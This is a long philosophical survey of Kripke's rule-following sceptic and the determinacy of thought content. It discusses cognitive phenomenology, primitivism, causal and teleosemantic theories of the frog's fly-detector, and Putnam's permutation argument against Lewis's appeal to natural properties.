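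Simplicity seems to favour plus, because quus₁ needs an extra clause. Kripke thinks this misunderstands the problem. Simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses when they don't know all the facts. The sceptic claims that even a being who knew all the facts, and so had no use for simplicity, would find nothing that makes one hypothesis true rather than the other. One could answer that simplicity helps make it true that she means plus, and isn't merely evidence for it. This is close to the view that words refer to the more natural candidate.

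Kripke reads Wittgenstein as saying that we should stop looking for a fact of this kind. We may properly say that the woman means plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases, and talk of meaning requires only this practice of checking one another. The practice explains why a teacher is right to correct a child who answers 5. But the whole community, including the teacher, has also done only finitely many sums, so their agreement fits quus₁ as well as plus. Anyone who believes that thoughts have determinate content will find that this solution gives up the first premise of the determinacy argument.

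### Kripke's headache

Kripke also considers whether meaning plus might be an experience with its own special quality, known to each of us by introspection. Suppose the woman gets a peculiar headache whenever she thinks of the plus sign. When she sees "68 + 57", she can't learn from the headache whether to write 125 or 5. If she takes it as a signal to write 125, the sceptic can ask what about the headache stops it from being a signal to write 5.

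A mental picture has a similar weakness to a headache, though it looks more useful. *The view that introspectible mental states determine meaning*, a set of notes on the argument, describes someone who sees a drawing of a cube in her mind whenever she says "cube". The same drawing can also represent a prism, and someone who took it that way might call every prism a cube. A picture of two heaps of marbles would not show what to do with heaps of another size. If she uses a second picture to interpret the first, the sceptic can ask how she should use the second, as he did with counting and quounting.

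Arif Ahmed gives a partial reply to Kripke. He agrees that it is unclear how an experience could guide someone on what to say about 68 and 57, but he doesn't think Kripke has shown that it can't. In his view, the fact that an experience could be applied in different ways shows only that experiences don't guide us the way tables and physical models do, where we look something up and then decide how to apply it. They might guide us in some other way.

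### An experience that needs no interpretation

Strawson, Horgan and Graham propose such a way. They think Kripke was wrong to treat the experience of meaning plus as a "raw feel", a sensation with no subject matter of its own. Pautz illustrates a raw feel with a depression that isn't about anything, and contrasts it with perceptual experience, which arguably has its content built in. Someone who sees a tomato doesn't first notice a red feeling and then interpret it as a sign of something round and red. If understanding "plus" is like seeing the tomato, the woman doesn't have to interpret her experience, and the regress never begins.

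Strawson presents this as an answer to Kripke, and he thinks that thinking of the number 2 doesn't require any particular causal surroundings. For thoughts about things in the world, he says God could tell what he was thinking about by looking into his mind, if God also knew his causal circumstances. Kripke's all-knowing observer examines the same mind and finds nothing that favours plus over quus. The two thought experiments can't settle the dispute, because each describes what God would find if its author were right.

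Laird Addis developed a similar idea in a chapter of Forrai and Kampis's *Intentionality* (2005). He holds that conscious thoughts contain "natural signs", properties of the thinker that represent something by their own nature, without habit, convention or causes. In one of his arguments, two people are alike except that one is thinking of mermaids and the other of unicorns. When asked what they are thinking about, they give different answers. Since mermaids and unicorns don't exist, they can't cause the difference, so it must come from something inside the two people.

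Addis grants that this shows only that an inner difference accompanies the difference in what they are thinking of, and that a further argument must show that the inner difference is a sign. For Kripke's problem, even the first step fails. A person who meant quus would answer 5 to "68 + 57", and we could ask what inner difference explained that answer. But a person who meant quus₁ would give the same answers as the rest of us all her life, so there would be no difference in behaviour for an inner difference to explain.

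Still, the reply answers the headache argument. Kripke shows that an experience without content can't be the source of its own content, and his opponents never claimed that it could. A finite state can also have a content that covers infinitely many cases. The thought that every whole number has a successor is about infinitely many numbers, and nobody has to run through them to think it. So it isn't a good objection that an experience lasts a moment while addition has infinitely many cases, though the experience must still have a content that covers them.

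Nothing so far explains why this experience has plus as its content and not quus₁. Introspection doesn't seem to help. The sceptic suggests that the woman's ordinary, unreflective understanding of "+" was an understanding of quus₁. To compare the two experiences, she would have to understand quus₁ in that effortless way and know that she did, and it is hard to see how she could. Readers who have just learned the definition of quus₁ may notice that thinking about it is unlike thinking about plus, but that is because they have the clause about ten billion digits in mind, and the sceptic doesn't suggest that the woman ever did.

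How serious the gap is depends on how experience is supposed to constitute content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two views. On the grounding view, the woman has a thought about plus in virtue of having a certain experience, which is more basic than the thought. We should then be able to describe the experience without mentioning plus, in a way that helps explain why the content is plus. Nobody has given such a description. On the identity view, which Pitt favours, having the experience and having the content are the same thing, so there is no gap between them to explain. But then saying that experience makes her think of plus amounts to saying that she thinks of plus and that this is a kind of experience. If that is true, it tells us something about what thinking is, but it doesn't explain what makes her think of plus rather than quus.

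### Goff's Mary

Philip Goff drew a different lesson in "Does Mary know I experience plus rather than quus? A new hard problem" (2012). His title alludes to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Many philosophers have concluded that experience involves more than the physical facts.

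Goff's Mary knows everything physical happening in a man's head as he hears and understands a sentence containing the word "plus". If his experience has its meaning built in, as Strawson believes, Mary still seems unable to tell whether he experiences the word as meaning plus or quus.

Physicalists usually explain what a thought is about by looking outside the head, for example at what causes it or at the purpose for which the mental representation developed. Goff argues that they can't do this for an experience with built-in content if consciousness depends only on what is happening in the head at the time. They would then have to find the difference between plus and quus in the brain alone, which makes Kripke's argument especially hard to answer. The content of such an experience may be narrow, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a narrow content could also be about quus.

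The old hard problem was to explain why there is something it is like to be in a certain brain state. Goff adds the task of explaining how a brain state could, on its own, give an experience a content that settles infinitely many cases. He concludes that consciousness is much harder to fit into a physical world if this kind of cognitive phenomenology exists than if all phenomenology is sensory.

Physicalists can reply in two ways. First, some theories of perception hold that an experience consists partly in a relation to the things we perceive. If such a theory were extended to understanding, the man's surroundings and history could help settle what he experiences "plus" to mean, and Goff's Mary, who knows only about the inside of his head, would be missing some of the relevant physical facts. Second, as with the Martian who can't tell rabbits from rabbit parts, Mary's ignorance doesn't prove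 that the brain leaves the question open.

The second reply is harder to defend for meaning than for colour. A physicalist who identifies a brain state with the experience of red has to explain why this seems surprising. Identifying a brain state with the experience of meaning plus also requires explaining what connects that state with one function on the numbers rather than any of the infinitely many others. Opponents of cognitive phenomenology may therefore take Goff's paper as a reason not to believe in experiences with such content, since his conclusion is conditional on their existence.

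### Meaning as a basic fact

If the content of an experience has no explanation anyway, perhaps we can leave out the experience. This is primitivism, which Boghossian defended in his 1989 survey of the debate. On this view the woman means plus, and no other fact makes this true. Kripke's sceptic finds no meaning among her calculations, dispositions and images, but we should expect that if meaning doesn't consist of such things.

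*Rule-Following and the Irreducibility of Intentional States* uses Kripke's rule-following argument to support a similar conclusion. Jaegwon Kim had held that we can define beliefs and desires by what they do, but not the feel of an experience. The paper argues that such definitions fail for beliefs and desires too, and its argument doesn't need the premise that beliefs have a feel.

Kripke conceded that treating meaning as a basic state "may in a sense be irrefutable", but he called the move desperate. He found the nature of such a state "completely mysterious". It would have to exist in a finite mind and yet contain, in some sense, the right answer to every addition problem. It was also not supposed to be an introspectible experience like a headache, yet each of us would somehow know, directly and with fair confidence, that we were in it.

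His first complaint also applies to the theory that experience fixes content, because an experience of meaning plus is a state of a finite mind that has to settle infinitely many cases. So Strawson and Horgan can't use it against Boghossian without it counting against their own view. It isn't decisive against either view, because Kripke describes how strange such a state would be without showing that it is impossible. Everyone who believes in general thoughts has to allow that a finite state can have a general content, and if it can, the infinity of cases doesn't by itself refute the claim that the content is basic.

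The second complaint affects them differently. A person ordinarily knows about an experience by having it, so if meaning plus is an experience, it is less mysterious that she knows she means plus. This is an advantage over a basic state with no feel, but only in explaining self-knowledge. The determinacy argument was supposed to show that determinate content itself requires experience.

### Pautz's dilemma

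Pautz's main objection is that appealing to experience gives either the physicalist's answer or Boghossian's, with a feeling added. He asks whether the experience of thinking that two plus two equals four is identical with some physical or functional property of the thinker. If it is identical with a functional property, a proposal to which Kriegel is sympathetic, then the theory faces the same difficulties as the theories of David Lewis and Jerry Fodor, who tried to explain content without cognitive phenomenology. Adding that some of the functional facts have a feel does not help with those difficulties.

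The property might instead be intrinsic to the brain. Pautz argues that a brain formed by accident in a vat could then think about the number four without ever having counted or acted on anything. He thinks no general rule leads from such a brain's firing rates and internal connections to particular functions on the numbers. So the theorist would have to accept as an unexplained fact that this pattern of activity goes with plus, and would gain little from identifying the experience with something physical.

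Suppose that the experience is distinct from every physical and functional property. It still doesn't occur at random, and Strawson speculates that it depends on something in the brain near the sensory regions. There must then be a principle of the form "whoever has brain property F has experience P, and so thinks that two plus two equals four." Nothing more basic explains why F goes with P and not with an experience of quus₁. Pautz follows J. J. C. Smart in calling such principles danglers, because they are attached to the rest of our theory of the world but not supported by it.

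The principles could be laws of nature, as dualists believe, in which case there might have been a world physically like ours where nobody had these experiences. Or they could hold with absolute necessity, which would rule out such a world and allow the theorist to call herself a physicalist. Pautz thinks the second version posits exactly the same things as dualism and differs only about what is possible. Both versions need unexplained principles for thoughts about plus, pictures on walls and everything else whose content experience fixes. He admits that this objection isn't conclusive, since every theory has some basic laws, but he thinks we should keep their number small.

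Pautz's own theory weakens the objection somewhat. He takes sensory content to be irreducible, so he too needs basic principles that link brains with experiences of colour and shape, and he can object only to the additional ones. It is unclear how many there would be. A thought seems to be built from concepts, so perhaps one principle for each simple concept, together with rules for combining them, would be enough. That would still be a long list, and nobody has yet stated any of the principles on it.

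Pitt would decline to choose between the two sides of the dilemma. He recommends agnosticism about how experience relates to the brain, because neither science nor philosophy has explained this even for ordinary sensations. We can still study experience from the inside, he says, much as chemistry would have been a good science even if it had never reduced to physics. This is sensible for someone who already has good reason to think that there is an experience of meaning plus, but it gives Kripke's sceptic, who doubts that anything about us favours plus, no reason to change his mind.

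If the principles are only laws of nature, they could have been different. There could be a world with the same brains, sums and textbooks as ours, in which F comes with an experience of quus₁. Natural selection couldn't have favored our laws over those, since the difference between them doesn't affect what anyone does. People there would say "By 'plus' we mean plus" as confidently as we do, and it would be true, because they would mean quus₁ by both uses of the word.

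## The frog and the fly: content from causes and biological functions

Frogs shoot out their tongues at small dark things that move past them, and in a pond most of those are insects. What a frog snaps at affects its survival, which has never been true of the difference between plus and quus₁ for anyone. Many philosophers think that the visual state that triggers the snap is a simple representation, but they disagree about whether it represents a fly, food, a small dark moving thing or a pattern on the retina. If causes or biological functions determine which of these it represents, they might also determine the content of human thoughts, and premise 2 of the determinacy argument would lose much of its support.

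### Three problems for causal theories

On the crudest causal theory, a type of state represents flies if flies cause every state of that type. Pitt finds three problems with theories that rely on causes alone.

Some properties always occur together, such as being a rabbit and being made of undetached rabbit parts in Quine's example. In Fodor's less exotic example, all the flies in a certain pond, and nothing else there, are small, dark and moving. The frog's state then has the same causes whether we describe them as flies or as small, dark, moving things.

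Many kinds of things can also cause the same state. A frog may well snap at a lead pellet flicked past it, and we would like to say that it has mistaken the pellet for a fly. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies or pellets, and the frog was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a human example, in which Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat in front of her. On the crude theory, her belief is that there is a cat or a small fox, which is true. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in such contents.

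Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a learning period fixes the content of a concept, and that mistakes become possible only afterwards. Fodor replied that someone who learned the concept of a cow by meeting only cows would probably have reacted the same way to a horse in the dark, had one appeared during that period. The learning period therefore doesn't exclude horses in the dark from the concept. Papic finds this reply convincing in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, a doctoral thesis on Kripke's sceptic.

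Finally, every cause has causes of its own. Light from the fly forms a pattern on the frog's retina, the pattern makes nerve cells fire, and their firing brings about the state that triggers the snap. The fly itself grew from a maggot, which hatched from an egg. A causal theory needs some reason to say that the state is about the fly rather than some other cause in this chain. Strawson calls this the stopping problem.

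### Strawson on thinking about a moose

In *Real Intentionality v.2* (2005), Strawson argues that a purely causal account implies far too much intentionality in the world. If an effect is about whatever it carries information about, then a puddle is about the moon it reflects and the traffic that shakes it. Almost everything would then be about something, and each thing would be about too much. If only D could have produced E, only C could have produced D, and so on back to A, then E carries information about every stage back to A, and so is about all of them.

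Strawson's main example is Lucy, who is thinking about a real moose called Mandy. Louis has an experience exactly like hers, but a freak brainstorm produced it and he has never had any contact with moose. Only Lucy is thinking about Mandy, because the two experiences have different causes. Yet Lucy's thought has other causes, including light waves and activity in her optic nerve. Strawson answers that her experience includes her taking it to be an experience of a particular animal. Given its causes, this "taking" makes the thought about Mandy and not about the light. Louis takes his experience in the same way, but no moose helped cause it.

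If Lucy mistakes a rock in the mist for Mandy the moose, the local causes of her experience don't include a moose. Strawson replies that she also takes the thing to be a physical object over there in the mist, which is enough to make her experience about the rock. He seems to rely on the rule that a perception is about whichever of its causes best fits what the perceiver thinks she is perceiving. The rule can be applied only if that thought already has a definite content, such as "physical object" as opposed to "light from a physical object". Strawson regards the ability to have thoughts with definite content as a basic power of conscious thought, but anyone who explains that content in another way could adopt the same rule.

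Strawson contrasts Lucy with an unconscious robot that collects purple pyramids. Engineers could train it in a simulator and then move it into a room with real pyramids. Strawson argues that its states would then be no more about the pyramids than about the signals reaching its control system. He adds that the robot would not be wrong about anything if the engineers moved it back, whereas a person who woke up in a simulator would be wrong about nearly everything around her. He concludes that either intentionality requires experience, or Daniel Dennett is right that there are no facts about intentionality, only convenient ways of predicting behaviour.

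Strawson moves too quickly past natural selection here. He lets his opponents cite anything about a person except experience, but then argues only that behaviour can't solve the stopping problem. He rejects evolutionary theories of content for two other reasons. He sees no deep difference between states that evolved for a task and other effects, and he finds it unfair that an animal should lack intentionality just because it arose by accident. Neither reason shows that a history of selection fails to pick out one link in the causal chain.

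### How selection gives a state a function

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. We have hearts because the pumping, not the noise, kept our ancestors alive. In 1991, Karen Neander defined an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for it. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function depends on what earlier glands did. Learning can also give a state a function, and perhaps training can do so in an artificial network.

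Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content in terms of such functions. Its great attraction is that it allows for error, because things can fail to perform their functions. It also doesn't presuppose a designer or any other mind that can already represent things.

Dretske turned to functions in 1986 and used marine bacteria as his example. Tiny magnets inside these bacteria pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. In that case the tiny magnets have misrepresented something if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions fit the history of selection, since the magnets helped the bacteria find sediment with little oxygen by responding to the field.

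Dretske suggested that a creature can represent a distant thing, rather than just the signs of it, only if it can keep learning new signs of that thing. Its state couldn't then represent the complete list of signs, because there would be no complete list. Whether this works is controversial, and it doesn't help with innate detectors like those of toads, which can tell prey-like shapes from others before they have ever caught anything.

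### Frog food or a small dark thing?

Ruth Millikan looks at how animals use a representation. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover, which helps them only if there is danger. On her theory, the splash therefore means there is danger here and now. She calls whatever makes the signal its producer and whatever responds to it the consumer. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same analysis to monkey calls, whose content depends on how the hearers behave.

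In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer. That mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so when the visual state coincided with food. So the state means that there is frog food here now. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, which solves the disjunction problem for this case. Light and retinal images have never fed a frog, which solves the stopping problem. Frogs also needed oxygen and gravity to catch their food, but a follower of Millikan can exclude these from the content because they are present whether or not the state occurs.

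Critics object that the theory makes the content too specific. A frog doesn't benefit from eating an infected fly, or from going after a healthy one with a crow standing beside it, so perhaps the state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of matching its states to such conditions. But frogs can't see nutritional value either, so it is unclear why "food" passes this test. The fact that small dark moving things were usually food doesn't explain the difference, because they were presumably usually uninfected too.

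Paul Pietroski makes a related objection with imaginary colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in a kimu represents the absence of snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result, and points out that a tortoise can represent something as food only if animals can represent properties they can't see.

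Neander looks at the producer instead. A frog's eye and brain can't detect nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. It favoured them for responding to things that were small, dark and moving, because such things were often nutritious. On her theory, the state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and a frog that snaps at a pellet isn't misrepresenting anything. Error is still possible, for example when a frog with brain damage snaps at the experimenter's hand. She solves the stopping problem by distinguishing means from ends. The visual system has the function of responding to objects by responding to light, not the reverse.

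Nicholas Agar thinks the frog's state represents small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez thinks it represents something like a fly, because that natural kind explains why the other properties so often occur together. The proposals differ on when a frog is wrong. The table compares them for three things that could cause the same state.

| What the state represents | Small dark beetle, edible | Lead pellet | Large pale moth, edible | Defender |
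|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | right | wrong | right | Millikan |
| Small dark moving thing | right | right | wrong | Neander |
| Small, dark, moving food | right | wrong | wrong | Agar |
| Fly | wrong | wrong | wrong | Martínez |

### Worms and antiworms

The philosophers' frog comes from experiments, published in 1959, in which Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded signals from frogs' optic nerves. Neander relies more on later work with toads. Ewert, Borchers and von Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, compared the behaviour of common toads with the activity of their nerve cells. The stimuli were black shapes moving across a white background. The researchers started with a square 2.5 millimetres wide and lengthened it by up to ten times. A "worm" was longer in the direction of movement, and an "antiworm" was longer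 at right angles to it.

The researchers showed the shapes to twenty toads from seven centimetres away and counted how often the toads turned towards them. The toads preferred worms to antiworms of the same size, and responded less to longer antiworms. The researchers compared these counts with the firing rates of 89 cells from six classes in the retina and brain. For worms, firing rates in all six classes had a correlation of 0.9 with the toads' behaviour. For antiworms, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.8 in five of the classes and reached 0.9 only in the T5(2) cells of the optic tectum, a visual area in the midbrain.

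Other experiments make it likely that these cells cause the behaviour, which the correlations alone don't show. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes recordings from freely moving toads. When a worm appeared, a T5(2) cell fired faster and faster, and the toad turned shortly after the peak. When an antiworm appeared, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. After damage to a neighbouring region that normally inhibits the tectum, neither the cells' firing nor the toads' behaviour differed between worms and antiworms. Electrical stimulation of the layer containing these cells made toads try to catch prey that wasn't there.

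The results support Neander's claim that the system responds to visible features. Ewert prefers to call the cells prey detectors because they don't respond only to worms, but he defines prey by the shapes that toads try to catch. So the name isn't evidence that the cells represent food.

Ewert also reports that in freely moving toads the tectal cells respond to an object's actual size, whereas cells in the retina respond to how large it looks from where the toad is. This is some evidence that the tectal cells represent the object, because the same image size on the retina can produce different responses. But the brain must work out the actual size from the signals that reach it, and Martínez, in a review of Neander's book *A Mark of the Mental*, argues that this supports the rival view that the cells represent patterns of light on the retina. According to a theorem of information theory,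 if one thing affects another only through a series of steps, the last step can't carry more information about the start than about the steps in between. So the tectal cells carry at least as much information about patterns of light as about insects. Neander can answer that her theory depends on the purpose of a response and not on amounts of information, and Lettvin and colleagues did describe what they had found as a system for detecting bugs. Martínez, however, doubts that there is always a determinate fact about what a system is responding to.

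Another of Ewert's findings adds to that doubt. Toads snap at the front end of a black worm moving on a white background, but at the back end of a white worm on a black background, which they usually miss. Both times they aim where light is turning to dark. Perhaps the state represents a local darkening rather than a small dark thing, and it isn't obvious how the history of selection could determine which.

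### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to explain content without appealing to functions. He proposed that a thought is about the kind of cause on which its other causes depend, but which doesn't depend on them. For example, zebras in the mist sometimes cause thoughts about horses. They would stop doing so if horses no longer caused these thoughts, but horses would still cause them if zebras didn't. For the frog, this proposal favours the view that its state is about small dark moving things. If such things no longer made frogs snap, flies wouldn't either, but if flies evolved to be bright white, frogs would still snap at small dark moving things.

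One objection is that the dependence itself needs explaining. The obvious explanation, that we mistake zebras for horses, presupposes that the thought is about horses. A second objection is that horses cause thoughts only through how they look or sound, so the dependence might ultimately be on appearances. Fodor could reply that horses can appear in endlessly many ways, none of which is essential. This resembles Dretske's answer about learning new signs.

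The theory has most trouble with properties that necessarily occur together. Nothing can break the link between horses and our thoughts without also breaking the link between undetached horse parts and those thoughts. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, Frances Egan argues that theories based on information or function have the same trouble with cows and undetached cow parts. Dan Ryder replies that the best explanation of why a visual system evolved to track objects refers to objects, not their undetached parts, just as we say that protons, not their undetached parts, attract electrons. He admits that this assumes some causal explanations are more natural than others.

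### How much does function settle?

With that assumption, function narrows the possible contents considerably. Millikan and Neander both exclude the retinal pattern, though Neander's way of doing so is more open to dispute. Neither has to include the fly's ancestors. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan accepts that it is often unclear exactly what natural selection has favoured, but she calls this indeterminacy "local, not holistic". We may be unable to choose between "food" and "small dark moving thing", but we can rule out unrelated contents such as "income tax".

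Choosing between those two is difficult because both properties helped make the system successful. The detector responded to small dark things, and frogs survived because those things were food. Neander prefers the visible features because they better explain how vision works. This is a good reason for a vision scientist to describe the state her way, but it doesn't show that a biologist explaining why frogs survive would be wrong to describe it Millikan's way.

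Karl Bergman argues that the remaining indeterminacy is harmless in frogs, since it resembles vagueness, and that there is good reason not to expect it in human beliefs and desires. This seems right about frogs, because once we know what the detector responds to and how the response helps feed the frog, a single correct label would explain nothing more about the animal. The first premise of the determinacy argument is about human thoughts, and it could be true even if frogs have no determinate thoughts. A theory of function can also draw on more facts about people than about frogs. A person can believe that a speck is small, dark and moving while doubting that it is food, and the belief and the doubt can affect what the person does in different ways.

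Appealing to consciousness wouldn't obviously help with the frog. Strawson, in *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, says that even spiders have intentionality if there is something it is like to be a spider, whether or not they have concepts or any sense that their experience is of something in the world. But Lucy's thought was about Mandy because Lucy took it to be about a particular animal. If a spider doesn't take its experience to be of anything in particular, Strawson needs some other way to decide whether it hears a fly or a vibration.

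His complaint about accidental duplicates is a more serious problem for teleosemantics. Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance to form an exact copy of him, now known as Swampman. The copy talks as Davidson would, but none of its parts has a history of selection, so on the standard theories it has no beliefs. But if it has experiences, it presumably seems to the copy that there are things around it, and that seems to be a state with content. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman may simply be wrong, just as people who knew nothing of chemistry could imagine water that wasn't H₂O. Even if they are mistaken and content doesn't require a history, it doesn't follow that history leaves our own contents indeterminate.

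### From frogs to arithmetic

Neander limits her theory to perception. It can't be extended directly to every concept, because thoughts about tomorrow aren't caused by tomorrow, and numbers presumably cause nothing. Papineau starts with desires instead. A desire is for whatever result led selection or learning to favour it, and a belief is true, roughly, under the conditions that guarantee that acting on it will satisfy the desires behind the action. If a hungry man goes to the fridge because of a belief, the content of that belief is that there is food in the fridge. Concepts that get their content this way might combine into new thoughts, such as a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia, though the details haven't been worked out.

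This doesn't distinguish plus from quus₁. A shopkeeper who adds up her bills gets the right money whether her concept is of plus or quus₁.

Functions help with one of Kripke's objections to dispositions. The man who keeps answering 10 to "6 + 5" may have been taught to calculate because doing so gives correct sums, in which case his habit is malfunctioning. Functions help less with the objection that he ought to answer 11, because most teleosemanticists regard them as descriptive facts that don't imply any "ought". The objection that our dispositions are finite also applies to histories of selection and learning.

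Neander's reply to a similar puzzle about colour suggests a way to answer this. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before 2040, or else it is blue. Neander argues that our eyes respond to green, because a system that responded to grue as such would need something like a calendar. In the same way, a brain that calculated quus₁ would need some means of detecting numbers with more than ten billion digits, and our brains have none. But they can't add such numbers either. The sceptic could say that their function is to add numbers of a manageable size, and that they have no function for larger ones. To insist that their function is addition without limit, we would have to say that addition explains their past success better than the restricted function does. Since both fit every sum anyone has ever done, "better" would have to mean something like "more natural".

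## Cats and cherries: permuted reference and natural properties

David Lewis gave the best-known defence of the idea that words and thoughts refer, other things equal, to the more natural candidate. He came to rely on it because of an argument by Hilary Putnam. Putnam argued that if the truth of whole sentences is the only constraint on what words refer to, then "cat" might just as well refer to cherries. Quine's undetached rabbit parts are at least always found where rabbits are, but the alternative referents in Putnam's argument need not have any connection with the things we seem to be talking about.

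### Changing every word at once

Suppose the world contains only a cat called Felix, a dog called Rex and the Eiffel Tower. Felix is asleep and Rex is awake. The Tower is taller than both animals, and Rex is taller than Felix. A small language has two predicates, "is asleep" and "is taller than", and a name for each thing.

A permutation replaces each thing with one thing and never uses the same replacement twice. Suppose Rex replaces Felix, the Tower replaces Rex, and Felix replaces the Tower. If we changed only what the names refer to, "Felix is asleep" would become false, because "Felix" would refer to Rex, who is awake. So we change what the predicates apply to in the same way. "Is asleep", which applied to Felix alone, now applies to Rex alone, even though he is awake.

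| Expression | Ordinarily applies to | After the permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Felix | Felix | Rex |
| Rex | Rex | the Tower |
| the Tower | the Tower | Felix |
| is asleep | Felix | Rex |
| is taller than | Tower and Rex; Tower and Felix; Rex and Felix | Felix and Tower; Felix and Rex; Tower and Rex |

A sentence is true if the thing or pair it names is on the predicate's list.

| Sentence | Ordinarily names | Now names | On the list? |
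|---|---|---|---|
| Felix is asleep | Felix | Rex | yes, both times |
| Rex is asleep | Rex | the Tower | no, both times |
| The Tower is taller than Felix | Tower and Felix | Felix and Rex | yes, both times |
| Felix is taller than Rex | Felix and Rex | Rex and Tower | no, both times |

The changes cancel out because we make the same replacements in the names and in the lists. Longer sentences keep their truth values too, because whether a sentence built with "and" or "not" is true depends only on whether its parts are. "Something is asleep" is true as long as the list for "is asleep" has something on it, and the permutation doesn't change the list's length.

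These lists describe the world only as it actually is. If Felix woke up, "Felix is asleep" should become false, but Rex would still be on the new list. Putnam dealt with this in his best-known example, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), by letting what a word applies to depend on the circumstances. He reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" in the sentence "A cat is on a mat" as follows.

| Circumstances | "Cat" applies to | "Mat" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" |
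|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| Some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as the ordinary one. In our world, where there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees under the reinterpretation. Putnam then showed that all the sentences of a language can be reinterpreted together in this way.

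### "Just more theory"

The obvious objection is that cats, not cherries, cause us to say "cat". Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. It adds sentences such as "Cats cause our uses of the word 'cat'" to what we already believe, and a permutation can reinterpret "cause" along with the other words so that these sentences stay true. Any further constraint would bring in new words that could be reinterpreted in the same way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Putnam concluded that if anything interprets our languages, we do.

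Lewis thought this reply misunderstood the causal theory. The theory requires that cats cause our uses of "cat", not merely that some interpretation makes the sentence about causes true. Likewise, an engineer who says that a bridge must be strong wouldn't accept a weak bridge and a new meaning for "strong". Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, agrees that the permutation argument doesn't work against causal theories. He thinks it threatens only views on which a word's reference depends on which interpretation of the whole language best fits the facts about its sentences.

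Lewis was one of them, so he needed another answer. Many physicalists also need one, since causes don't determine whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, and numbers presumably cause nothing.

### The best interpretation of Karl

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked what we could learn from them about his mind. He answered that Karl has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation assigns to him, whether or not anyone carries out that interpretation. The best interpretation is the one that comes closest to satisfying a few general principles about people, which Lewis thought we all grasp in understanding what beliefs and desires are.

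One principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour largely rational, but this isn't enough by itself. Pautz describes Karl reaching for something round. Reaching would be rational if Karl wants a round thing and believes that one is in front of him, but also if he wants a saucer of mud for its own sake and believes that he is about to get one.

Lewis therefore added a principle of charity: we should interpret Karl as mostly believing what is reasonable on his evidence and as having reasonable basic desires. A man looking at a round thing has good reason to believe that something round is there and no reason to believe in the mud. Charity doesn't require Karl's beliefs to be true. If he were a brain in a vat, most of them would be false, but they could still be reasonable given what he seemed to see.

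Lewis then worked out what Karl's words mean, on the assumption that Karl mostly says what he believes. At first he expected a little indeterminacy to remain. He wrote in 1975 that one good grammar could make "gavagai" true of rabbits and another could make it true of their time-slices, "and that's that". But he denied that two interpretations could satisfy all his principles perfectly and still give Karl radically different beliefs. Finding such a pair, he said, would show only that we hadn't yet found all the principles. This approach is sensible for someone already sure that thoughts have determinate content, but it gives Quine no independent reason to agree.

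### Why green beats grue

In the 1980s, Lewis answered Putnam by appealing to naturalness, an idea he credited to G. H. Merrill. The most natural properties are the fundamental ones that physics describes, such as electric charge. Lewis measured how natural any other property is by the length of its shortest definition in fundamental terms. The definition of a cat would be enormously long, but Putnam's new meaning for "cat" would take even longer to define, because it involves cats, mats, cherries and trees. Lewis proposed that, other things equal, the correct interpretation assigns the more natural meaning. Philosophers call this reference magnetism.

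Williams argues that this rule follows from Lewis's general account of simplicity, though it can look like one invented to get rid of Putnam's examples. Lewis also used that account to explain what a law of nature is. For him, the laws belong to the theory that best combines simplicity with fitting and predicting what happens. Suppose someone adds to a complete physics a law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. No atom ever travels that fast, so the addition makes the theory less simple without making it fit the facts any better, and therefore isn't a law.

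An opponent could make the longer theory look simple by inventing a predicate "P" that applies to things just when that theory is true. All of physics could then be stated as the axiom "Something is P". To prevent this, Lewis required us to compare theories only after writing them out in terms that stand for fundamental properties. Williams applies the same test to theories of what words mean. If it takes n symbols to define what "is asleep" ordinarily applies to, the obvious definition of what it applies to after the permutation takes at least n + 1, because it also needs a symbol for the permutation. So the permuted interpretation is rejected as less simple.

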